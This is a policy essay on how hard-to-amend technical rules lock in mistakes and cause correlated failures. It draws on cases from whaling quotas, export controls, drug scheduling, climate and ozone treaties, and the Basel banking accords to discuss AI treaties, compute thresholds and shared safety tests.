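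Suppose a country closed its most advanced AI laboratories to comply with a treaty. The researchers would find other work, perhaps abroad, and the country would lose its place in the field. If the other members voted to relax the limit three years later, it could not resume where it had stopped. Before agreeing to close the laboratories, it would therefore want the limit to be hard to relax. A country whose companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would want the limit to be hard to tighten. Both would ask for a veto, and the resulting treaty could not be changed in either direction unless both agreed.

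So the rigidity that makes a mistake last also gives countries the confidence to comply. A treaty that members could rewrite every year would carry little risk of rule lock-in, but a government might not close a laboratory to comply with it. Boockmann and Thurner acknowledge, however, that if members cannot change a treaty that no longer makes sense, they may ignore it or leave, in which case the veto does not protect anyone's investment.

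### The EU's 250 days

Domestic legislatures can usually act faster. The EU is not a country, but it passes laws in a similar way, and its first substantial amendment of the AI Act went from proposal to approval in just over seven months. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the amendment on 19 November. The European Parliament adopted its first set of changes on 26 March 2026 and reached a provisional deal with the member governments on 7 May. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The governments, meeting in the Council, approved it on 29 June.

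The result was Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The process had taken 250 days. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying six days later, but the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

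A treaty amendment making the same changes could have failed at several points where this regulation could not. The Council decides such laws by qualified majority, so no single government could veto it. No national parliament had to ratify it. It applies in all 27 EU countries, including any whose government disliked it, so no country remained under the old dates.

The same 27 governments move much more slowly when they revise the EU's founding treaties, because every country has to ratify the change. They signed the Treaty of Lisbon in December 2007. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008, then approved it in a second referendum in October 2009 after the EU gave Ireland several assurances. The treaty took effect that December. Getting from signature to entry into force took almost three times as long as the entire process of passing the AI amendment. Since the countries were the same, the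 procedure probably explains much of the difference, although the Treaty of Lisbon was also a much bigger change.

The speed of the AI amendment will not reassure everyone. Lawmakers' most urgent correction was to a timetable that industry found too demanding, and if they can postpone safety duties in 250 days, companies have less reason to prepare early. This is a domestic version of the problem that Boockmann and Thurner describe. The amendment also had an unusually firm deadline and broad support.

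Without such a deadline, domestic law can stay out of date for decades. The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies go on selling about 62,000 chemicals already on the market without first showing they were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency could restrict a chemical only by the "least burdensome" means that would give enough protection. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

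After that, nearly everyone who followed the subject knew that the act did not work. If the agency could not ban asbestos, which causes cancer, it had little hope of banning anything else, and for the next 25 years it did not try to use that power against another chemical already on the market. No adequate reform became law until 2016, when Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. Unlike a treaty amendment, that change needed only a majority in each house and the president's signature, not the consent of any foreign government.

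The mistake at least stayed within one country, so others could act without persuading Congress. While the American law was stuck, dozens of other countries banned asbestos, and the EU agreed in 1999 to do so by 2005.

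## Technical parameters in past treaties that proved mistaken

An easy amendment procedure helps only if members use it. From 1949, whaling countries could change their catch limits within a few months, but they kept a badly designed limit until 1972.

### The blue whale unit

Antarctic whaling companies agreed on quotas in the early 1930s after overproduction caused the price of whale oil to collapse. They assumed that one blue whale gave about 110 barrels of oil and worked out equivalents for other species. Governments later adopted this measure, the blue whale unit. The Schedule, a binding annex to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 units a season and counted one blue whale as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

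The preamble to the whaling convention acknowledges that whalers had overfished one species after another, but the governments that signed it did not know how many whales were left. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, describes how scientists from Britain, Norway and the United States settled on a catch limit of 16,000 in 1944. This would halve the 1937/38 catch, and they assumed that whales had recovered somewhat during the war. The American delegation proposed 15,000 and the British 20,000, but everyone agreed that having a limit mattered more than the exact number. The Norwegian scientist admitted that if the guess was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past".

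The unit would have caused trouble even with a better number. Suppose a catcher boat has time to kill six whales:

| Species hunted | Whales killed | Units filled | Oil at 110 barrels a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 6 | 6 | 660 |
| Fin | 6 | 3 | 330 |
| Humpback | 6 | 2.4 | 264 |
| Sei | 6 | 1 | 110 |

All the fleets shared one limit, and the season closed when they reached it. A captain who spent his time on sei whales left most of the quota to his rivals. A blue whale counted as two fin whales, so it stayed the better target until it took more than twice as long to find and kill. By then blue whales were already scarce, and a crew hunting fin whales would still take any blue whale it met. The limit did not protect a species as it became rarer, since the fleets could legally have filled all 16,000 units with blue whales.

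Large whales give more oil for each chase under any rule, so the unit did not create the preference for them. Britain's figure of 20,000 was a limit on the total number of whales, regardless of species, and Holt thinks it would have led to even more killing of blue whales. The whales needed a separate limit for each species.

Most fleets hunted the larger species first, according to *Sealing, whaling and krill fishing in the Southern Ocean* (Hofman, 2016). The exception was Japan, which wanted sei whales for their meat. Whalers killed a record 29,400 blue whales in the Southern Ocean in the 1930/31 season. Antarctic expeditions killed about 2,200 in total between 1961/62 and 1978/79, partly because a ban began in 1964.

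Members of the International Whaling Commission could amend the Schedule by a three-quarters vote, but a country that objected within about 90 days was exempt from the amendment. A footnote in the commission's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) records that when the commission tried to hold the limit at 14,500 units, the countries with Antarctic fleets (Norway, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union) all objected. Hofman gives the quota for the following season as 17,600 units, more than in 1946.

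In 1961 the International Whaling Commission asked independent scientists to assess the stocks. They recommended a halt to hunting blue and humpback whales, which the commission adopted in 1963 and 1964, but members could not agree on separate quotas for the other species until June 1972. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1972) replaced a single limit of 2,300 units with limits of 1,950 fin whales, 5,000 sei and Bryde's whales, and 5,000 minke whales. Nobody objected, and the new limits became binding on 5 October, just over three months after the meeting.

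So the amendment passed quickly once the whaling countries wanted it. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Holt quotes, observed that members lowered the limit only once their fleets could not fill it. Separate limits also came too late to solve the problem. A new system in 1974 relied on estimates of each stock that scientists could not make with any confidence, and in 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling.

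### Computer speed in export controls

Export controls on computers are the closest precedent for AI compute thresholds. From 1991 Western governments rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and required a licence to sell fast machines to certain countries. Since 1996 governments have coordinated these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is voluntary and members apply the lists through their own laws, so the speed limits bound exporters, but governments had no treaty duty to impose them.

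According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), regulators wanted to rate each computer with a single number that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. People defend training compute thresholds today for much the same reasons. Leaving out software was a weakness then too, because better software could sometimes double a computer's performance on a task without changing its rating.

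In January 1996 the United States required a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted five revisions of the controls since 1993, the latest of which raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS. By January 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That is a 27-fold rise in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months.

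The president could make these changes by sending Congress a report, so the main threshold kept up with the market reasonably well, but secondary thresholds in the same regulations did not. When officials rewrote the rules in 2006, they found a 500 MTOPS threshold in another section that they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A separate control on sales to countries accused of supporting terrorism still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985.

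Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in MTOPS as a measure. By 1999 people had linked ordinary computers, which were not subject to export controls, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the United States set the following year. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which machines needed a licence. The formula also counted the short calculations that cheap chips had begun to do for sound and video. This overstated the chips' scientific ability by up to a factor of two and made mass-market machines seem closer to special-order supercomputers than they were.

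After GAO's criticism, a panel from government and industry designed a replacement. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously that December, and the United States put it into force in April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the processor's peak rate of high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. A computer that scored above 0.75 needed a licence.

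The bureau's own examples show that the new formula left clusters of small servers uncontrolled. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary processors, each rated at 0.0052 trillion operations a second, scored 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024 ≈ 1.6, more than twice the limit. But if a buyer put the same number of equally fast processors into 256 four-processor servers and joined them with standard network cables, the exporter counted only one server, which scored about 0.006, less than a hundredth of the limit.

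The bureau did this because China already had clusters of ordinary machines among the world's fastest computers, so a licence requirement would have achieved little. But the change did not solve the problem GAO had described, and governments largely stopped trying to control such clusters. The new threshold did not last long either. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, members agreed to raise it in December 2009.

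The old formula lasted 15 years, although officials raised its thresholds every year or two. Each increase relieved complaining exporters, but it may also have let governments put off asking whether the speed of a single machine was still worth measuring.

### "Intrusion software"

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added the tools for making and operating "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, to their control lists. Companies were selling spyware such as FinFisher to governments that violated human rights, and members wanted to require a licence for those sales. They defined intrusion software as software that gets past a device's defences or monitoring and then extracts data or changes how a program runs.

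People who defend computers do many of the same things as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small attack to prove it is real. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the controls would have covered these demonstrations, and that security companies including Symantec and FireEye thought the definition also covered their protective products. A researcher might have needed an export licence before showing a foreign company how to break into its own software. Just Security had warned early on that countries would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher but not automatic updates.

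The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015. It withdrew the draft after a flood of objections, many about the Wassenaar wording itself, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Talks among the Wassenaar members then moved slowly. In December 2017 the members agreed on definitions that exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017).

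The correction took four years, although every member had to agree to it. The arrangement is voluntary, so the United States did not have to apply the faulty wording in the meantime. It did not issue its own rule until October 2021, and that rule included both exemptions. The EU put the original wording into its export law at the end of 2014 and did not add the exemptions until December 2018, so European researchers worked without them for about four years.

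### Cannabis in the strictest schedule

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, a binding treaty, sorts drugs into schedules. Governments placed cannabis in Schedule I, which subjects it to general control, and also in Schedule IV, alongside heroin. Schedule IV is for drugs that are especially liable to abuse and have little medical value to offset that risk, and the treaty encourages governments to ban them outright.

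The original decision was based on little evidence. Transform (2020), a group that campaigns for drug reform, says governments made it without a scientific evaluation and under the influence of racist and colonial attitudes. The group has an interest in saying so, but the World Health Organization did not fully review cannabis under the convention until 2018. The WHO then recommended removing it from Schedule IV, partly to make medical research easier, according to DW's *UN drug agency votes to loosen control on cannabis* (2020).

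Cannabis had been in Schedule IV for 59 years when the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs corrected the mistake by removing it. The correction needed one majority vote in the Commission, which has 53 member states, and no country had to ratify it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) recorded the 2 December 2020 vote as 27 to 25, with one abstention, so it would have been a tie if one country in favour had voted against.

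Listing cannabis in Schedule IV had made the mistake harder to correct. UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* notes that the schedule's controls generally discouraged medical use, which is where evidence of a drug's value comes from. Uruguay and Canada had legalised recreational cannabis by 2018, before the vote, although the convention does not allow it. The correction was also small, because cannabis remains in Schedule I. The 25 countries that voted against the change did not accept that the original listing was a mistake.

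### The country lists of the climate convention

The UN climate convention of 1992, a binding treaty, classified countries by listing their names in annexes. Annex I listed the developed countries, mostly those that belonged to the OECD, a club of rich economies, in 1992, and former communist states in Europe. Annex II listed a smaller group that also had to help poorer countries pay. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, also binding, set numerical emission targets for Annex I countries, listed in its own Annex B, but none for other countries.

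The lists fairly described which countries were rich and which had caused most of the emissions up to 1992. But governments had named the countries without setting a test, such as a level of income or emissions, for moving a country from one list to another. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but stayed outside Annex I. China became the largest emitter in about 2006 and had no target. Many developing countries did not regard this as an error, because they thought countries with a longer history of emissions should act first.

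Even countries that wanted to change their listing found it hard. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, blames onerous procedures and contentious politics. Turkey was on both of the convention's lists and considered itself too poor for Annex II. Members agreed in 2001 to remove it from that list, and the *Amendment to the list in Annex II* took effect in 2002 by tacit acceptance. Belarus, by contrast, asked to take on a Kyoto target. Members approved this in 2006, but three-quarters of them had to ratify the change, and it never took effect. Governments had made the lists hard to change so that countries could not easily escape their duties, but the same procedure prevented Belarus from taking on a new one.

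Governments never brought the country lists in the annexes to the 1992 UN climate convention up to date. They worked around them 23 years later with a new treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015, which has every country set its own target. The 1992 annexes are still in force.

### Hydrofluorocarbons

People usually cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone as a success, but its members also created a problem. When they restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, industry needed substitutes to use in refrigerators and air conditioners. One substitute was hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. According to NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, people chose HFCs because they contain no chlorine or bromine, the elements that destroy ozone.

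That judgement about ozone was correct, but HFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide. Scientists knew about the warming effect early on, and governments included HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The Montreal Protocol sorted chemicals by their effect on ozone, so its members had no duty to limit HFCs and good reason to adopt them. Du Toit (2024), in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, finds that members' actions under the treaty significantly increased HFC production and use. By 2016 use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment*, fast enough to double in five to seven years.

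The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2009. Nobody had previously proposed adding chemicals that do not harm the ozone layer, and opponents could argue that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. Supporters answered that the protocol had created the problem, so its members had a moral duty to solve it. Climate Home News considers this more convincing than the legal argument, which relied on wording in the protocol's 1985 parent treaty. Using the protocol was also practical because its members already had institutions that dealt with the same industries.

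Members adopted the correction, the Kigali Amendment, in October 2016, seven years after the first proposal. The negotiations nearly failed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The amendment is binding on countries that ratify it. It took effect in 2019 and will cut HFCs by 80 to 85% by the mid-2040s.

Switching to HFCs was still better than doing nothing, because the chemicals they replaced destroyed ozone and were mostly even stronger greenhouse gases. The negotiators' mistake was to assume that chemicals safe for the ozone layer needed no limits.

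### Which mistakes governments fixed quickly

| Mistaken rule | Binding on states? | How governments corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue whale unit | Yes | Three-quarters vote, with a right to object | 26 years (1946–1972) |
| MTOPS formula for computers | No | Agreement of all members, then national rules | 15 years (1991–2006) |
| "Intrusion software" wording | No | Agreement of all members, then national rules | 4 years (2013–2017) |
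| Cannabis in Schedule IV | Yes | Majority vote of a 53-country commission | 59 years (1961–2020) |
| Climate country lists | Yes | A new treaty that worked around them | 23 years (1992–2015) |
| No limits on HFCs | Yes | Amendment that countries ratify | 7 years from first proposal (2009–2016) |

People remember these cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often governments get a technical number right. A fair test must also include early numbers that lasted. In 1972 governments agreed on a convention to protect Antarctic seals, which Hofman calls the first agreement to regulate the hunting of a marine animal before a modern industry had begun. An annex set cautious catch limits, including 175,000 crabeater seals a year. The limits have caused no trouble, but they have not really been tested, because no commercial sealing industry ever developed there.

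The Montreal Protocol limits a weighted total of chemicals, in which a tonne of each counts according to its estimated power to destroy ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1, for example, and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. Negotiators set these weights in 1987 and described them as estimates that members would review. Scientists have since revised some of the estimates, but members still use the original weights.

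The Montreal Protocol's weighted total of chemicals works in the same way as the blue whale unit, but it succeeded because the chemicals are interchangeable in their effect on the ozone layer. A country that uses one tonne less of CFC-11 and 1.25 tonnes more of CFC-113 does roughly the same harm, whereas sparing six sei whales does nothing to replace a blue whale. Members also soon agreed to phase out these chemicals completely, after which small errors in the weights hardly mattered.

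Who was harmed by a mistake explains more about how quickly it was corrected than the formal procedure does. The cannabis change needed only a majority vote and took longest, while the change to the wording on intrusion software needed the agreement of about 40 governments and took four years. The intrusion software controls and the MTOPS thresholds were too strict for companies that had money, lobbyists and examples of the harm, and officials heard from them at once. The cannabis rule was also too strict, but the patients and researchers it harmed had little influence on drug diplomacy. The whaling limit was too lax, and the countries that profited from it could refuse any change. The HFC rule was also too lax, but it was easier to correct because industry already had substitutes for many uses.

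Six cases are too few to prove this pattern, and the two rules that governments revised most readily were also the two non-binding ones. But the EU's quick postponement of duties under the AI Act fits it. If the pattern holds for an AI treaty, companies would press governments to loosen a threshold that was too strict, but one that was too lax might last until an accident drew attention to it.

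## The Basel capital accords and the risk of everyone failing together

If an international rule contains a wrong number, everyone who follows it can be misled at once. Correlated failure occurs when many actors fail together because they rely on the same rule, model or assumption. Bank regulation is a good place to study it because supervisors in many countries have shared detailed numerical rules since 1988, and many banks in those countries got into trouble together in 2008.

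Central bankers and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions write these rules in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which meets in Basel, Switzerland. The committee agreed Basel I in 1988, Basel II in 2004 and Basel III in 2010.

### How the rules set a bank's capital

A bank funds its lending mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which comes mainly from shareholders. If a bank has lent 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 of capital, it can lose up to 8 and still repay the depositors. Shareholders earn more on their money when the bank makes the same loans with less capital, so banks have a reason to hold as little as the rules allow. The basic rule is:

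capital = 8% × risk weight × exposure

The exposure is the amount at stake, such as the size of a loan, and the risk weight depends on the type of asset. The law professor Roberta Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, gives the weights that mattered most before the 2008 crisis:

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital for an exposure of 100 | Most a bank could hold with capital of 8 |
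|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | 8 | 100 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | 4 | 200 |
| Highly rated mortgage securities | 20% | 1.6 | 500 |
| Government bonds | 0% | 0 | No limit |

The low risk weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when lenders gave them mainly to people with good credit whose homes were worth much more than the loan. Governments that wanted more home ownership also favoured it. By the mid-2000s, American lenders were making subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, expecting that rising house prices would let the borrowers refinance. Banks packaged the payments from these loans into securities, and rating agencies rated many of them as highly as securities backed by much safer loans. The risk weight stayed the same as the loans became riskier, much as a fixed compute threshold does not change as training methods improve.

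Under the risk weights, a bank with $40 of capital could hold either a $1,000 mortgage or $2,500 of mortgage securities, so banks shifted toward the securities. They also moved loans into separate companies that financed themselves with short-term debt, which let the banks hold little or no capital against those loans. In January 2007 these companies had about $1.2 trillion of this debt outstanding, and nearly half of the institutions sponsoring them were outside the United States.

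When American house prices fell in 2007, banks' short-term lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped lending to many banks. Those banks had to sell securities quickly to raise cash. The prices of the securities collapsed, and even banks that had sold nothing had to mark down their holdings.

Romano reports that banks held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and were more heavily concentrated in them. She concludes that the Basel rules drew banks to these assets. The comparison supports her conclusion but doesn't prove it, because banks also held securities they had packaged themselves and not yet sold.

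### One correlation for every bank

Basel II let large banks replace the fixed weights with their own estimates of risk, which they put into a shared formula. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula. Without an adjustment for the length of a loan, which does not apply to mortgages, it is:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD]

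- K is the capital the bank needs, as a share of the exposure.
- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year under normal conditions.
- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults during a downturn.
- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a position on the bell curve into the probability of falling below it. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.
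- 0.999 is the confidence level. The capital should cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.
- ρ is the correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the state of the economy and so rise and fall together.

If ρ were zero, borrowers would default independently. A bank with very many small loans would lose almost the same share every year, and the formula would require no capital. Capital is for years when unusually many borrowers default together, so the amount required depends heavily on ρ. Banks estimate PD themselves, and those using the advanced version also estimate LGD, but the committee fixed ρ for all banks, at 0.15 for mortgages.

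Take mortgages with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.090. With ρ at 0.15, the fraction inside the outer Φ is about −1.23, which corresponds to a probability of 11%. In the worst year in a thousand, then, 11% of the mortgages default:

K = 0.20 × (0.110 − 0.01) ≈ 2.0%

With ρ at 0.30, about 22% of the mortgages default in such a year:

K = 0.20 × (0.224 − 0.01) ≈ 4.3%

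Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 but the rule sets it at 0.15. A bank that estimated probability of default and loss given default perfectly would still hold less than half the capital it needed. It would run out about once in 115 years, instead of the once in 1,000 years that the committee intended. Every other bank using the formula for similar mortgages would be short by the same proportion and would run out in the same year, because in the formula a single factor, the state of the economy, drives all the losses that capital has to cover.

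The committee derived its correlations for mortgages and other consumer loans partly by working backwards from large banks' own capital figures and partly from supervisors' records of past losses, so some of those banks' beliefs became part of the rule. The committee chose the 99.9% confidence level partly to protect against errors in estimates and models, but in this example that margin covers less than half of the shortfall a wrong ρ can cause.

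The formula was also a compromise suited to an international rule. More advanced models calculate capital from everything a bank holds, so a bank with all its mortgages in one city, for example, would need more. The committee thought this too complex for most banks and supervisors, so it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan. It left supervisors to deal case by case with banks whose loans were concentrated.

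### Warnings before 2008

Economists had already warned that shared risk models could make banks fail together. *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (Persaud, 2000) described banks that limited their "daily earnings at risk", often the loss they expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. They calculated it from past price movements. If a bank's limit is $10 million and a volatile week raises its estimate to $15 million, it has to sell about a third of its holdings to get back under the limit. If many banks use similar models and data, they all sell the same assets on the same day. Prices then fall further, which raises the estimates again and forces more sales.

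Persaud repeated the argument after the crisis had begun, in VoxEU's *Why bank risk models failed*. He writes that the models were built as if each user were the only one. An asset rated as safe attracted so many buyers that it became overpriced and dangerous. He recalls that many officials had dismissed such warnings as too extreme to be realistic.

In May 2001 seven researchers, most of them at the London School of Economics, sent the Basel Committee a response to its draft of Basel II. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts et al., 2001) objected that banks forecast risk as if, like the weather, it were unaffected by how people respond to the forecast. But when banks act on a risk forecast, they change the market. By October 1998, for example, many banks and funds had borrowed yen to buy dollars. When the dollar weakened, they all tried to sell at once, and it fell from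 131 yen to 112 in two days.

Normally, when a nervous bank sells, bolder investors buy. In simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues describe, applying the same limit on measured risk to everyone stopped the bolder investors from buying, so prices fell further and some markets collapsed that would otherwise have survived. They also expected Basel II to make banks lend too much in booms and too little in recessions, because measured risk is lowest when times are good. They ended their summary of these concerns with a call to reconsider Basel II "before it is too late."

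The selling in 2007 and 2008 looked much like what they had described. According to Romano, as prices fell, banks' risk models led them to sell similar assets at the same time. But Basel II's formula for loans had only just started to apply in some countries, so the crisis was not a test of it. Since 1996, banks had been allowed to use their own models for assets they traded, so the crisis is better evidence about those models.

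### How well the complex rules measured risk

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and his colleague Vasileios Madouros tested whether risk weights had helped to identify weak banks. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, these 37 banks' risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios, which divide capital by unweighted total assets, were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

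The result was the opposite for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed: the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that these banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted measure picked up, or that detailed rules may work better for simple banks. The study shows that supervisors could learn little from a much more elaborate rule about the banks whose failure mattered most, but it does not show that crude measures are always best.

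The best evidence on banks' own models comes from Germany. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used central bank records on loans from 1,603 banks. Only the 45 largest banks adopted the model-based approach after 2007, and they had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the capital each of these banks had to hold therefore depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others.

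Many companies had borrowed from more than one of these banks, so Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year, when only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. Banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was no smaller. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for their model-based loans.

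Behn and colleagues found that the gap was largest on new loans, so banks were not simply lowering their estimates when a loan moved to the new approach. They think the reform changed banks' incentives and made the models less accurate as a result. Using a variety of methods is weak protection against correlated failure when everyone gains from the same mistake. These banks did not share a model, and many had more than 100 each, but the rule rewarded low estimates, so their errors tended to go in the same direction.

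Nobody could have made this comparison if every loan had moved to the new approach on the same day.

### How much of the blame belongs to Basel

According to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, banking regulation relies mainly on national law and on international "soft law", meaning standards that do not legally bind states. The Basel accords are soft law, so any country can depart from them without breaking a treaty, which reduces rule lock-in. Their legal status does less to prevent correlated failure, because countries adopt the standards anyway. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) finds that many developing countries adopt Basel standards that suit them badly, partly because they are concerned about their reputation and ability to compete.

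The committee has also revised its rules several times. After the crisis it required more capital and added a leverage ratio, but Romano points out that it kept the risk weights and the preference for mortgages. In December 2017 it completed Basel III with an "output floor", which limits how much banks can reduce their required capital by using their own models. If the standard weights require $100 million of capital, a bank's models cannot bring the requirement below $72.5 million.

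Countries are applying this last part of Basel III at different speeds. The EU started in January 2025, and its law raises the floor from 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030, 22 years after the crisis. British regulators postponed their start to January 2027. American regulators published a draft in July 2023 and, after banks objected, announced in September 2024 that they would rework it. A standard can therefore be slow to correct even when no treaty binds countries to it.

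The American record also complicates the case against Basel. The United States was still moving to Basel II when the crisis began, and its regulators had adopted their own rule letting banks use credit ratings to determine how much capital to hold against securities. The low risk weight that helped draw American banks to mortgage securities was therefore partly a national decision. American regulators also required a leverage ratio that Basel did not, and they could have demanded more capital for subprime loans. Romano thinks they didn't partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes.

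Banks also imitate one another without prompting from regulators. *Appreciating diversity* summarises three reasons given by the economists Goodhart and Wagner: governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, no single bank pays for the extra danger it creates by resembling the rest, and bankers tend to follow the herd. Goodhart and Wagner's 2012 paper, *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, criticises Basel III for ignoring how similar large banks have become. Romano accepts that banks herd, but she argues that the accords steered them towards the same assets, because the assets that needed the least capital were the same everywhere. On what seems the fairest reading of the evidence, Basel probably made a shared mistake larger and more widespread, but banks and national governments could have made much of it without Basel.

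Supporters of common rules also worry that countries will undercut each other. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* recounts that before 1988 countries had a patchwork of capital rules, some based on leverage ratios and some on risk weights. A government could help its banks win business abroad by letting them hold less capital. Even Daníelsson and colleagues, who feared that similar models would make banks behave alike, wanted supervisors to use their discretionary powers uniformly across countries to prevent this. A common minimum prevents undercutting and still lets a country set stricter rules.

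### The case for different rules

Romano wants countries to keep some differences in their rules. If banks in different countries face different incentives, fewer of them will follow the same bad strategy, and regulators can compare the results. She makes an exception for simple rules such as a leverage ratio, which is safer for countries to share because it does not favour any particular asset.

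Romano's proposal, first made in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014), would let a country depart from Basel if other members approved. They would then monitor the departure and end it if they found that it increased the risk to the world's financial system. To do this, they would have to measure that risk, and Romano herself doubts that anyone can, citing a survey that found 31 different measures of it. In 2005, reviewers who trusted the prevailing models might well have refused to let a country treat mortgages as dangerous for its banks if they thought the change would disrupt lending.

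The argument for diversity can also be put mathematically. Suppose 20 states can either write their own rules, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, or all adopt one shared rule with the same 10% chance of being wrong.

| | 20 separate rules | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of states with a wrong rule | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no state is wrong | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one state is wrong | 88% | 10% |
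| Chance that at least half are wrong | About 7 in a million | 10% |
| Chance that all are wrong | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10% |

Both arrangements produce the same average number of mistaken states, so neither is better if each mistake does a fixed amount of harm. But harm often grows faster than the number of mistakes, because states that got the rule right can help the others and show them what to change. If the harm equals the square of the number of mistaken states, the average harm is 5.8 under separate rules and 40 under a shared rule.

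A shared rule might also be more accurate, since 20 countries can pool their experts. In the example with squared harm, though, pooling would have to cut the chance of error from 10% to below about 1.5% for the shared rule to do better. The comparison also assumes that separate states make independent mistakes. If they copy one another's laws or hire the same advisers, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and the risk will be much closer to that of a single shared rule.

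In the opposite case, one state's mistake is enough to harm everybody. The chance of disaster is then 88% with separate rules and 10% with a shared rule.

### Shared AI tests and thresholds

For AI, much depends on whether a rule is meant to find a danger or to contain it. Suppose three countries test the same new model, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they use the same test, the chance that all three miss it stays near 10%. If they use different tests that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.1%. Only one country has to find the problem, provided that it tells the others and they believe it. Since a few companies supply the same models to many countries, a blind spot in a common test would let the same dangerous model into all of them.

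Containing a danger is different, because if a developer can train a dangerous model in the country with the weakest rule and the model can then do harm anywhere, 20 separate limits protect people only as well as the weakest of them. This is a more serious form of the undercutting problem from banking, and it is the best argument for a common minimum. An agreement could require every country to test advanced models before release but let each choose some of its own tests, so that countries would be less likely to all miss the same dangers.

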